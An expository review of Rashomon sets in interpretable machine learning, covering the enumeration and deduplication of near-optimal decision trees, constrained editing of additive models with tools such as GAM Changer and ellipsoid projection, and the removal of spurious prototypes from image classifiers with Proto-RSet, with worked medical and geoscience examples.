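Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if the models are well organised, but they cite no experiment. The longest list in the TimberTrek paper has 1,365 trees. Arslan and colleagues consider lists of more than a million trees impractical for real-world analysis, even though their own program scored 10 million for fairness. A program can loop through that many trees, but in a ring display of a million trees, most of the grey sectors would be much narrower than a pixel.

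Filtering may not shorten such a list enough. If 2.4% of 10 million trees met Mei's requirement, she would still have 240,000 to look through. She could rank them by a second measure and look at the best few dozen, or add requirements as she found trees she disliked.

Storing the full list of trees can also take a lot of memory. TreeFARMS, the program by Xin and colleagues that lists the trees, saves space by storing subtrees and grouping those with equal loss. If 1,000 subtrees could go on the left of the first question and another 1,000 on the right, and every combination is accurate enough, the program stores 2,000 subtrees to represent a million trees. PRAXIS, the approximate method by Heile and colleagues, needs up to 10,000 times less memory than TreeFARMS.

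If the list is still too large, the analyst can draw trees from it at random. Xin and colleagues found that a 25% sample was usually enough to recover the highest and lowest importance of each input, but a sample can easily miss a rare tree.

### Trees that make the same predictions

Many trees on a list are the same model in a different form. One tree might test whether someone has more than three prior offences and then, if so, whether they are under 25. Another might test the same conditions in the opposite order. If both predict reoffending only when both conditions hold, they make the same prediction for every possible person. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees *predictively equivalent* and find them by reducing each tree to a minimal logical formula and comparing the formulas.

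*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that the time and memory this method needs can grow exponentially for some trees, and that it can misjudge equivalence unless two conditions hold. The method also treats yes-or-no questions about the same input as unrelated. Suppose one tree predicts reoffending for everyone under 30, and another for everyone who is under 40 and also under 30. The trees make the same predictions, because everyone under 30 is also under 40, but the method treats their formulas as different.

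McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, take these links into account. Their program goes through the list and maintains a small set of test cases on which no two of the trees kept so far make all the same predictions. If a new tree's predictions on these cases differ from those of every kept tree, the program keeps it. If they match those of a kept tree, the program compares the two trees in full. It then either discards the new tree as a duplicate or finds a case on which the two differ and adds that case to the set. Each new tree needs at most one full comparison, and the program was several orders of magnitude faster than the earlier methods.

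The table gives the average number of trees left at each stage, for trees up to three questions deep and a tolerance of 0.01:

| Data | Full list | After TreeFARMS's own filter | After the 2025 method | After the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 |
| FICO | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 |

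On the COMPAS data, only one tree in 20 is a distinct model. Even the shortest lists may contain trees that differ only in impossible cases, because the 2026 method does not detect links between different inputs. In the breast cancer data, for example, two trees might disagree only about cell nuclei with a large area and a small perimeter.

Duplicates distort any conclusion based on counting trees. A model that appears in 50 forms takes up 50 times as much of TimberTrek's display as a model with one. The order of questions can also be arbitrary, so Mei's observation that most trees start with prior offences is weak evidence that these matter most. Duplicates do not affect her finding that every tree includes prior offences, because it does not depend on counting.

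Some users will still want to see the duplicates, because the order of the questions matters when information is missing or expensive. If a person's age is unknown, a tree that starts with age can't make a prediction, but an equivalent tree that starts with prior offences still can if the person has only one. A doctor may prefer the version that starts with the cheaper test. It therefore makes sense to choose a distinct model first and then one of its forms.

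### Comparing models as dots

TimberTrek organises trees by their rules, which makes it hard to compare hundreds of them on the same measures. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) presents a tool for making this comparison. The tool draws each model as a dot, and the user picks three measures, such as training accuracy, test accuracy and number of endpoints, for the two axes and the colour.

Jin intends VAR for machine-learning models in general, but both examples contain only decision trees, 152 for the FICO data and 32 for COMPAS. In both, some trees that did well in training did worse on test data, where some small trees did about as well as larger ones. VAR has a second mode that fills the space between the dots with colours calculated from nearby models. This makes broad trends easier to see, but no model lies in those spaces, so the colours may suggest patterns that do not exist.

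Five experts first screened the models with their usual numerical methods and then with VAR. Their comments were mostly favourable, and one said the colours saved considerable time. The most common complaint was that dots overlapped, and some experts wanted to compare several heatmaps side by side. The paper reports no timings and does not compare the models the experts chose with each method. Three of the five worked at Jin's university, and all had backgrounds in computing, visualisation or data analysis. Their comments suggest that analysts find the tool convenient, but are little evidence of whether a lender or judge could use it or whether it leads to better choices.

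### A dashboard for mixed model types

ARSA ML, a dashboard built by Woźnica and colleagues, shows different kinds of model together. It takes the boosted trees, forests, neural networks and other models that an AutoML package has trained. Users can see how the number of near-best models grows with the tolerance before they set it. The dashboard then lists those models with their scores and the three inputs each relies on most, although these inputs are missing for some models because the package does not report them.

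It also calculates the lowest and highest probability that the near-best models predict for each case, which shows how much the choice of model matters to individuals. If an applicant's predicted risk of default runs from 35% to 62% and the bank refuses loans above 50%, the decision depends on which model the bank picked.

*Ambiguity* is the share of cases in the data set on which at least one near-best model disagrees with the best one. *Discrepancy* is the largest share on which any single near-best model disagrees with the best one. Suppose the only two other near-best models disagree with the best one on 4 and 5 out of 100 applicants, with no applicant in both groups. Ambiguity is then 9% and discrepancy is 5%.

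A user who selects models by two metrics can weight each metric, and the dashboard then picks one model. The dashboard does not display a model's rules or how its prediction changes as an input rises, so an expert could notice that a model relies heavily on age but not that it predicts a lower risk for older people.

Woźnica and colleagues did no user study. Their comparison of AutoGluon and H2O supports conclusions about how the two packages' models differ, but not about whether the dashboard helps anyone choose. They also acknowledge that someone could use their results to find the package that makes x-hacking easiest.

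## Editing an additive model without losing accuracy

An expert can change just the part of an additive model they dislike, whereas to remove one branch of a decision tree they have to look for a different tree. Each input to an additive model has its own curve, so a doctor who sees the predicted risk dip at a temperature of 103°F can flatten the dip and leave the other curves alone. But the doctor can't tell by looking whether the edited model is still accurate. Zhong and colleagues describe the set of accurate additive models with a formula, which a computer can use to find the accurate model closest to what the doctor wants.

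### From the loss to an ellipsoid

Their curves consist of flat steps. The program divides each input into ranges, or *bins*, and gives each bin a weight, which it adds to the score of every patient in that bin. The list of all the weights, ω, therefore describes the whole model.

For a given set of bins, the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, with its lowest point at ω\*. Near that point, a second-order expansion gives a good approximation:

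$$L(\omega) \approx L(\omega^*) + \nabla L^T(\omega - \omega^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\omega - \omega^*)^T H (\omega - \omega^*)$$

The gradient ∇*L* contains the slope in each direction, and the Hessian *H* contains the curvature. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, so the middle term disappears. With a tolerance of ε, the condition for belonging to the Rashomon set becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\omega - \omega^*)^T H (\omega - \omega^*) \le \varepsilon.$$

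This is an ellipsoid around the best weights. Dividing both sides by ε and writing *Q* for *H*/(2ε) gives a simpler form, in which ω*c* is the centre:

$$(\omega - \omega_c)^T Q (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

The left side measures how far a model is from the centre and approximates the share of the tolerance that the model uses. A model at a distance of 0.72 has a loss about 72% of the way from the lowest loss to the limit.

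The ellipsoid is exact for linear models with squared error, as Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) note in *ElliCE*. For models that predict probabilities it is only approximate, because the bowl is steeper on some sides than on others. Zhong and colleagues therefore use the ellipsoid above as a starting point and adjust *Q* and the centre to minimise

$$\det(Q)^{1/(2m)} + C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\max(L(\omega) - \theta,\, 0)\right],$$

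where *m* is the number of weights and θ is the highest loss allowed. An ellipsoid gets larger as the determinant of *Q* gets smaller, so the first term favours a large ellipsoid. For the second term, the program draws random models from the ellipsoid, calculates their true loss and adds a penalty for any that exceed the limit. With a large *C*, almost all of the final ellipsoid lies inside the Rashomon set. The adjustment took between 12 seconds and about 7 minutes on four data sets.

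The ellipsoid can still leave out much of the set. Zhong and colleagues found that it would have to grow by 1% to 15% in each direction to cover the whole set. With 30 weights, a 5% increase in each direction multiplies the volume by 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, so a search of the ellipsoid can miss suitable models.

The formula also makes it quick to try simpler curves. Merging two neighbouring bins forces their weights to be equal, which restricts the models to a flat slice of the ellipsoid, and this slice is itself an ellipsoid. Calculating it takes about a thousandth of a second, compared with 5 to 19 minutes for a new ellipsoid. If no merged model is accurate enough, the slice is empty, as all the slices were on a small set of diabetes data.

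### The nearest monotone curve and the nearest requested curve

Suppose an expert says that the risk must never fall as input *j* rises. The computer looks for the model closest to the centre that meets this requirement:

$$\min_\omega \; (\omega - \omega_c)^T Q (\omega - \omega_c) \quad \text{subject to } \omega_{j,k} \le \omega_{j,k+1} \text{ for every bin } k$$

If the answer is at a distance of 1 or less, it lies in the ellipsoid and the expert can use it. Otherwise, no model in the ellipsoid meets the requirement.

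Take an invented input with two bins, whose weights are 1.0 and 0.4 at the centre. The risk falls from the first bin to the second, which the expert rejects. If *Q* has 4 for each bin and no link between them, the distance of a model with weights *a* and *b* is 4(*a* − 1.0)² + 4(*b* − 0.4)². The nearest model that doesn't fall has both weights at 0.7, and its distance is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The table also shows what happens with a larger drop, and with a second bin that has less curvature:

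| Weights at the centre | *Q* | Nearest weights that don't fall | Distance | In the ellipsoid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.4) | diag(4, 4) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.72 | yes |
| (1.0, 0.2) | diag(4, 4) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.28 | no |
| (1.0, 0.2) | diag(4, 1) | (0.84, 0.84) | 0.512 | yes |

In the last row, the penalty for moving the second bin is only a quarter as large, so most of the change is in that bin. The result is the weighted average (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.84, the same merging rule as in isotonic regression. In a real model, *Q* also links the bins of different inputs, so the other curves shift slightly to compensate.

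An expert may instead draw the exact curve they want. If ω*req* contains the requested weights, *projection* finds the model in the ellipsoid that is closest to them:

$$\min_\omega \; \|\omega - \omega_{req}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } (\omega - \omega_c)^T Q (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

The projected model can lose the property the expert wanted. In the second row of the table, suppose the expert asks for a flat curve with both weights at 0.6. That model lies outside the ellipsoid, here a circle of radius 0.5 around (1.0, 0.2). The closest point in the circle is about (0.65, 0.55), so the projected curve still falls slightly. An analyst can prevent this by adding the monotone condition to the projection problem, which then has a solution whenever the ellipsoid contains a monotone model.

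### Why thinly populated bins move freely

The curvature for a bin depends on how many people are in it. Turbal and colleagues write out the Hessian for models that predict probabilities, and each person contributes *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their predicted risk. If a bin holds a share π of the people, all with the same predicted risk, changing its weight by *d* raises the average loss by about

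$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \pi\, p(1-p)\, d^2,$$

leaving out any penalty on large weights. Suppose the lowest loss is 0.30 and the tolerance is 1% of it, or 0.003, and the predicted risk in the bin is 28%. If the bin holds 20% of the people, its weight can move by about 0.39 before the model leaves the set. If it holds 0.2% of them, the weight can move by 3.9, which is enough to change their predicted risk from 28% to 95%, or to about 1%. Bins where the risk is close to zero also move easily. At a risk of 1%, each person adds only a twentieth as much curvature as at 28%.

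Such large changes also show why the starting ellipsoid needs adjusting. Raising the weight by 3.9 increases the loss about as much as the formula predicts, but lowering it by 3.9 increases the loss only half as much, so the true set extends further down than up.

Turbal and colleagues give a general formula for how far one person's score can vary within the starting ellipsoid. For someone with inputs *x*, the score can be up to √(2ε *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*) above or below the best model's. They use this to advise rejected loan applicants to make changes that would lead to approval even under the least favourable model in the ellipsoid, in case the lender replaces its model with another equally accurate one.

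Zhong and colleagues fitted a model to data on 24,508 intensive-care patients. Its curve for the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood, had a deep dip in the bin at around 330. Only about 0.01% of the patients, roughly three people, were in that bin, so the data barely constrain its weight. Of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a dip at the same place, while in some of the others the curve jumped up instead. The 70% figure estimates the share of the ellipsoid's volume where models have the dip, not the probability that the dip is real.

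The researchers also cite work that attributes the jump to missing values filled in with the average. This would give many patients the same value, which is hard to reconcile with a bin of three people unless the filled-in values fall in a neighbouring bin. Under either explanation, a doctor has little reason to keep the dip. One requested curve without the dip was already inside the ellipsoid. Another, which set the level differently, was outside, and its projection kept a small jump.

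### Edits to a diabetes model

Zhong and colleagues also tried some hypothetical requests on a model that predicts whether a pregnant woman has diabetes, using data from 768 women and a tolerance of 1%. The model's curve for blood pressure generally fell but jumped up at a reading of about 60.

Finding a curve that never rises took 0.04 seconds. The computer removed the jump mainly by raising the step to its left, and the result was inside the ellipsoid. The researchers then drew two curves, one with the left step raised and the other with the steps on both sides of the jump at the same level. Both were outside the ellipsoid. Projection took less than 0.003 seconds each time and returned curves that still had a small jump.

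An accurate model without the jump therefore existed, but projection didn't return it because the researchers had asked for particular weights. Similarly, they requested a lower curve for body mass index that still rose throughout, and the projected curve was lower but didn't necessarily keep rising. An expert who cares about the direction of a curve should state it as a requirement instead of drawing an example.

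The speed removes the wait for retraining, but a possible edit is not necessarily right. Zhong and colleagues give no medical reason why the risk of diabetes should fall as blood pressure rises.

They tested what the tolerance does to accuracy on new cases by drawing 1,000 models from the ellipsoid for each data set. The table gives average test accuracy:

| Data | Best model | Drawn models, tolerance 1% | Drawn models, tolerance 10% |
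|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Intensive care | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| FICO loans | 72.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| COMPAS | 69.6% | 68.3% | 64.9% |

With a tolerance of 1%, an edit reduces accuracy little or not at all on three of the data sets and by about a point on COMPAS. A tolerance of 10% is much less safe. With it, the AUC of the intensive-care models fell from 0.803 to 0.784, though they otherwise seem unaffected.

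### Editing by hand with GAM Changer

GAM Changer, the program by Wang and colleagues, lets people edit a curve without any such limit. It runs in a web browser and shows one curve at a time, starting with the input that affects predictions most. The user selects a stretch of the curve with the mouse and picks a tool:

| Tool | Effect on the selected bins |
|---|---|
| Move | Raises or lowers the weights |
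| Interpolate | Replaces the weights with a straight line or a series of equal steps |
| Make monotone | Makes the smallest change that stops the curve from falling, or from rising |
| Align | Gives every bin the weight of the leftmost bin, the rightmost bin or their average |
| Delete | Sets the weights to zero, so that the input has no effect there |

The monotone tool uses isotonic regression. It works on any stretch of the curve, so a user can create a U-shape by making the risk fall over one stretch and rise over the next.

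After each edit, a panel recalculates the model's accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC, and compares them with those of the original model and the previous version. The user can calculate these figures for all cases, those in the selected stretch, or a group such as women. Another panel compares the people in the selected stretch with everyone else on every other input and lists the largest differences first, so a user who edits the curve for old age can see that the change mostly affects women.

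The program saves each edit as a separate version with a timestamp and a note explaining the reason, so an auditor can later review the changes. Users can undo an edit or return to any earlier version, and they must confirm every edit before saving the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this stops a user from overfitting the model, adding a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating its predictions.

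Analysts who prefer code can use InterpretML, a free library for training additive models. Its tutorial, *Interpretable Classification*, shows a one-line command that makes a finished curve monotone. *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion, explains why the library's developers leaned towards making curves monotone after training. When they imposed the requirement during training, the pattern it was meant to remove tended to reappear in the curves for correlated inputs. For example, if the curve for age is not allowed to fall, the curve for years in work can fall instead.

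Editing afterwards avoids this because the other curves stay as they were. However, they can't adjust to the change, which may reduce accuracy somewhat. Zhong and colleagues' method lets the other curves adjust, so part of a rejected pattern could move into the curve for a correlated input. The expert should therefore compare all the curves before and after the edit.

### Edits to a sepsis model and a pneumonia model

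Wang and colleagues describe a session in which a physician on the GAM Changer team used the program to edit a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician worked on a video call with three other researchers. The data came from 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model used seven measurements, such as temperature, and 83 keywords from the descriptions of the children's complaints. It represented breathing rate and blood pressure as differences from what is normal for the child's age.

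| Input | Pattern in the model | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks at 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Temperature | Risk dips between 103 and 104°F | Flattened |
| Temperature | Several small dips between 104 and 105.5°F | Made to rise throughout |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls at more than 21 breaths a minute below normal | Flattened |
| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates from 7 to 40 breaths above normal | Made to rise throughout |
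| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls as pressure drops further than 15 points below normal | Flattened |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk fluctuates at 60 to 80 points above normal | Straight line |

The dip at 103°F may reflect treatment, because doctors who give a child medicine for a fever may wait to see whether it works before they treat for sepsis. The physician worried that a child could die because the child's temperature fell in one of the dips and the model raised no alarm.

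For the breathing rate, the monotone tool removed the fluctuations but kept a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. A straight line would also have removed the fluctuations, but it would have erased the plateau. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at these rates without having sepsis, so the plateau probably contains real information.

The blood-pressure edits involved a judgement about which errors are worse. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had a pressure more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably mistakes. The physician still wanted the model to assign a high risk to such readings, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. For the same reason, the team kept a sudden rise in risk at more than 95 points above normal, where the readings were probably also wrong. They note that they would edit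 a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm there.

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital. They report an AUC of 0.865 before the edits but give no figure for afterwards. Even a full set of scores would be hard to interpret, because the model predicts which children received treatment. If doctors had delayed treating children with a temperature of 103°F, removing the dip could make the model worse at predicting treatment but better at finding sepsis.

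The team that removed the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model also edited the model's curve for age. The predicted risk of death dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. Few patients were that old, and those who live so long may be unusually healthy. The physicians did not want to risk denying them care without strong evidence that they are safer, so the team gave them the same predicted risk as slightly younger patients. The predicted risk also jumped by 4.89 percentage points between ages 86 and 87. The team replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, so that patients just under 87 would not miss out on care.

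The edit for the oldest patients lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, and the model now predicted death for two who had survived.

### What an unrestricted edit can cost

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, measured how much accuracy a model loses after much larger edits. Their model, trained on sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, predicts where an earthquake will make wet ground slide sideways, usually towards a river. It predicted less sliding where groundwater was very shallow, although shallow groundwater leaves more of the soil wet and should make sliding more likely.

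The researchers fitted smooth monotone curves to the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that they trusted, and used them to replace both curves completely. They replaced the curve for distance from the river with a single step. They also changed parts of three tables that describe how pairs of these inputs act together. The results on test sites were clearly worse:

| | Original model | Edited model |
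|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 82% | 72% |
| Recall | 70% | 71% |

Precision is the share of predicted slides that happened, and recall is the share of actual slides that the model predicted. The edits corrected the predictions for 56 sites and introduced errors for 109 others.

The faults that prompted the edits can explain only a small part of the five-point loss in accuracy. The wrong curve for shallow groundwater was based on 21 training sites, two of which had slid. A similar fault, for shallow groundwater combined with strong shaking, was based on 35. Together these are about 1% of the roughly 5,100 training sites, so correcting only these two faults should lower accuracy by at most about one point. Most of the loss must have come from changes where the data were plentiful. For example, the original model predicted less sliding under the strongest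 shaking, and the researchers replaced this with a curve that rises throughout.

Hsiao and colleagues suspect that soil type, which they had no data on, explains why some strongly shaken sites stayed in place. If so, the edited model might do better in another earthquake. The test sites can't show whether it would, because they came from the same earthquake as the training sites.

Projection would have kept the loss within a chosen limit and shown the researchers which of their changes conflicted with the data. An analyst can check a hand edit without an ellipsoid by calculating the edited model's loss and comparing it with the limit. The ellipsoid is useful when the edit fails this check and the expert wants the closest model that passes.

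Small edits can add up to overfitting if the user keeps adjusting curves to fix individual cases. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes this problem in a model that finds *overshooting tops*, domes of cloud that strong updraughts push above a thunderstorm. The researchers edited two of its curves by hand and found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse. They recommend making the first round of edits with the training data and only then checking the model on separate validation data. They also advise against major changes based on a single case.

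Higher recall after an edit doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Here recall rose from 7.0% to 14.4% while precision fell only from 51.9% to 48.7%, but the edited model also marked more than twice as many pixels, and lowering the cut-off would have raised recall too. The labels also recorded all storm convection, of which overshooting tops are only a part, so the scores don't measure how well either version finds the tops.

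### Why overall accuracy can miss a harmful edit

An edit to a few bins affects only the people in them, so its effect on overall accuracy is the change within that group multiplied by the group's share of all cases. For the pneumonia patients over 100, this gives

$$\frac{28}{5000} \times \frac{2}{28} = 0.0004.$$

Within the group, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. Even if the edit had made the model wrong about all 28 patients, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about half a percentage point. Accuracy also stays the same unless a prediction crosses the cut-off. With a cut-off at 50%, lowering a patient's predicted risk from 45% to 5% doesn't change accuracy, although a hospital that ranks patients by risk might now send that patient home.

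GAM Changer's figures for the selected stretch make such changes much easier to see. These figures are less reliable for small groups, since two extra errors among 28 patients could be due to chance. In the sepsis and pneumonia sessions, the team calculated them on training data, which can make a model look better than it is.

Projection has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only the average loss. In the earlier example, an edit could raise the predicted risk from 28% to 95% for 0.2% of people and still leave the model in the Rashomon set. To protect small groups, an analyst can limit how far each weight moves or set a separate limit on each group's loss.

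Neither the overall figures nor the local ones help when the records are misleading. In the invented hospital described earlier, asthmatic patients have a 5% risk of death according to the records, but their true risk under ordinary care is 20%. Suppose a doctor requests the correct figure and the analyst projects the request into a Rashomon set with a tolerance of 1%, measured by the Brier score. The closest permitted risk is about 14%, which ranks asthmatic patients above the others, whose risk is 10%, but understates the danger by almost a third. If the doctor has good evidence for 20%, the analyst should make the edit by hand and accept the worse score.

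## Removing wrong evidence from an image classifier

An expert can edit an additive model because each input means something on its own. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and a doctor could learn nothing from a curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects the prediction. Prototype networks instead base their predictions on larger parts of an image, which people can look at and reject. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) shows one such network for skin lesions. The network's evidence that a lesion was benign included a coloured patch that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions.

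### How a prototype network works

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images, called *prototypes*. Their main example identifies 200 species of bird and has ten prototypes for each. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A standard image network, the *backbone*, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell contains a list of numbers that describes one region of the photograph.
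2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates its distance from every cell and keeps the smallest distance, *d*.
3. It converts *d* into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The score is high if some region closely resembles the prototype.
4. The last layer multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up for each species and converts the totals into probabilities.

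For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow head scored 1.447. If these were the only two prototypes and both had a weight of 1, the network would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 92%.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar region from a training image of the same species, so people can see what the prototype represents. Chen and colleagues found that these networks were about as accurate as ordinary networks with the same backbones.

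Looking at the prototypes can reveal wrong evidence. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) reports that a network had learned to recognise some birds by the branches or sky behind them. In medicine, the wrong evidence may be a text marker on an X-ray or a coloured mark on the skin. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, calls reliance on such clues a primary reason models transfer badly between hospitals.

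However, people can misread a prototype. Elhadri and colleagues point out that the picture does not show whether the network responds to colour, shape or texture, and that the network sometimes relies on a region other than the highlighted one. A prototype that appears to show a bird's head may therefore respond partly to the background.

### Removing a prototype with Proto-RSet

Until recently, removing a prototype properly meant retraining the network. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called Proto-RSet. The method trains one network, freezes its backbone and prototypes, and varies only the last layer's weights. Each image then has fixed similarity scores, so finding the best weights is a multiclass logistic regression. The loss is bowl-shaped, so the good weights form approximately an ellipsoid, as they do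 for additive models.

To save memory, each prototype counts only towards its own class. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, this reduces the number of weights from 400,000 to 2,000, and the entries in the matrix describing the ellipsoid from 160 billion to 4 million.

Removing prototype *j* means requiring its weight to be zero. This cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid, as merging two bins of an additive model does, and the user can then remove another prototype in the same way. If *w*ⱼ is the prototype's weight at the centre and *Q* is the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, the nearest model without the prototype is at a distance of

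$$\frac{w_j^2}{(Q^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

If this value is more than 1, the slice misses the ellipsoid, and the program warns the user that every model in the set uses the prototype.

Take an invented network with two prototypes for one species, a branch and a wing, each with a weight of 3. *Q* has 0.25 for each prototype and 0.20 for the link between them, because they usually respond to the same photographs:

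| Change | Branch weight | Wing weight | Distance | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Branch removed, wing unchanged | 0 | 3 | 2.25 | no |
| Branch removed, wing adjusted | 0 | 5.4 | 0.81 | yes |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | no |

Deleting the branch without adjusting anything else makes the model too inaccurate, but increasing the wing's weight recovers most of the lost accuracy. Similarly, when Donnelly and colleagues removed a prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, from a real network, the weight of another prototype for that species rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

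Users can also set a minimum weight for a prototype. The models that meet this minimum no longer form an ellipsoid, so the program applies the minimum after all the removals.

### What the frozen layers leave out

Proto-RSet covers only networks with the same backbone and prototypes. If the branch was such a good clue that the network never learned to recognise the wing, no choice of weights can add the wing as evidence. The program can offer more prototypes by picking random regions of the training images, but the backbone still determines how the network represents those regions.

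Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* that varying the last layer "probes only a small part of the model space". They train several networks at once, each of which first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing pattern or beak shape, and then uses these to predict the class. The networks share a backbone, each has a small trainable add-on, and training rewards them for predicting different concepts from the same image. The expert gets a small number of networks that use different concepts, whereas Proto-RSet offers infinitely many reweightings of a single network's evidence.

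As with additive models, the accuracy guarantee covers only an approximation of the training loss, so users still need to measure accuracy on new images.

### Removing coloured squares from a bird classifier

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, each with six backbones, for a total of 18 combinations. They spent 72 hours of processor time tuning the original network for each combination. Computing the set of good weights then took less than 20 minutes in every case.

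They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each network, one at a time. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Refitting the last layer after each removal could also preserve accuracy, but it was far slower.

They also ran a study with lay users. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They trained networks on these photographs and picked one that did much better in training than on photographs without squares, which suggested that it relied on the squares. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed a square.

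The researchers asked 51 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. They excluded 20 people who found fewer than three of the 27 or who removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The remaining 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes. The researchers then gave the same removal requests to three other methods. The table shows averages and standard deviations, with accuracy in percentage points on photographs without squares:

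| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Retrain the last layer, with a penalty on removed prototypes | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet needed about a forty-fifth of the computing time of ProtoPDebug, the program by Bontempelli and colleagues, even though ProtoPDebug's time covers only one training run and Proto-RSet's covers every update during the session. Retraining only the last layer took four times as long as Proto-RSet and was about as accurate. But this retraining only penalises the weights of prototypes the user has removed, which doesn't force them to be exactly zero, so those prototypes can still affect predictions.

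Removing the prototypes of squares did not make the network better at recognising birds in photographs without squares, probably because these prototypes score low on such photographs and removing them changes little. The damage occurred during training, when the network could rely on the squares instead of learning more about the birds, and Proto-RSet cannot undo that. ProtoPDebug can teach the network new features, but its results varied widely from user to user.

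On average, the users also removed at least 53 prototypes that were not among the 27 on the researchers' list. Some of these may have partly shown a square, while others may have been good evidence. The small loss of accuracy suggests that the network had much more evidence than it needed.

Donnelly and colleagues also examined the results for one user who had found all 27. The model from Proto-RSet still had seven prototypes that mostly showed squares, all of which the user had missed. ProtoPDebug's model had 21 such prototypes, because rejected prototypes can return during retraining.

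### A skin-cancer model and an ignored warning

Donnelly and colleagues trained a prototype network on HAM10000, which they used as a set of 11,720 images of benign and malignant skin lesions in seven categories. They judged that ten of the network's 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. They describe this as editing by non-experts, so the result shows that the network could maintain its accuracy without the nine prototypes, but not that a dermatologist would have rejected the same ones. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the network missed more or fewer melanomas.

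When they tried to remove the tenth prototype, which seemed to show background, the program warned that every model in the set required it. They overrode the warning by deleting the prototype from the original network, computing a new set of models and repeating the other nine removals. Test accuracy fell to 57.9%.

The program correctly predicted that removing the prototype would make the network less accurate on these images. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a clue such as a ruler or a coloured patch could improve accuracy on both. So the fall to 57.9% shows that the prototype helped predict the labels in this collection, but not that it was medically sound evidence.

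Skin-lesion images can contain strong clues of this kind. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks on two other sets of such images after removing more and more information about the lesion. They first blacked out the lesion, then covered its outline with a rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to hide the lesion's size. This last rectangle usually covered at least 70% of the image. Even then, a network could detect melanoma with a higher AUC than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on a benchmark of 100 complete images. The two results come from different images, so they don't show that the network was better than the doctors. But with the lesion hidden, the network should have done little better than guessing unless the rest of the image contained clues to the diagnosis.

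The warning also depended on which other prototypes were available. In a later test, Donnelly and colleagues added 25 prototypes from random regions of the training images. Nine of these mostly showed background. They could then remove those nine and all ten of the original targets, including the one that had triggered the warning. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the same test accuracy as the original. The images therefore contained other evidence that could replace the tenth prototype, although some of the new prototypes may also respond to the background in ways their pictures don't show.

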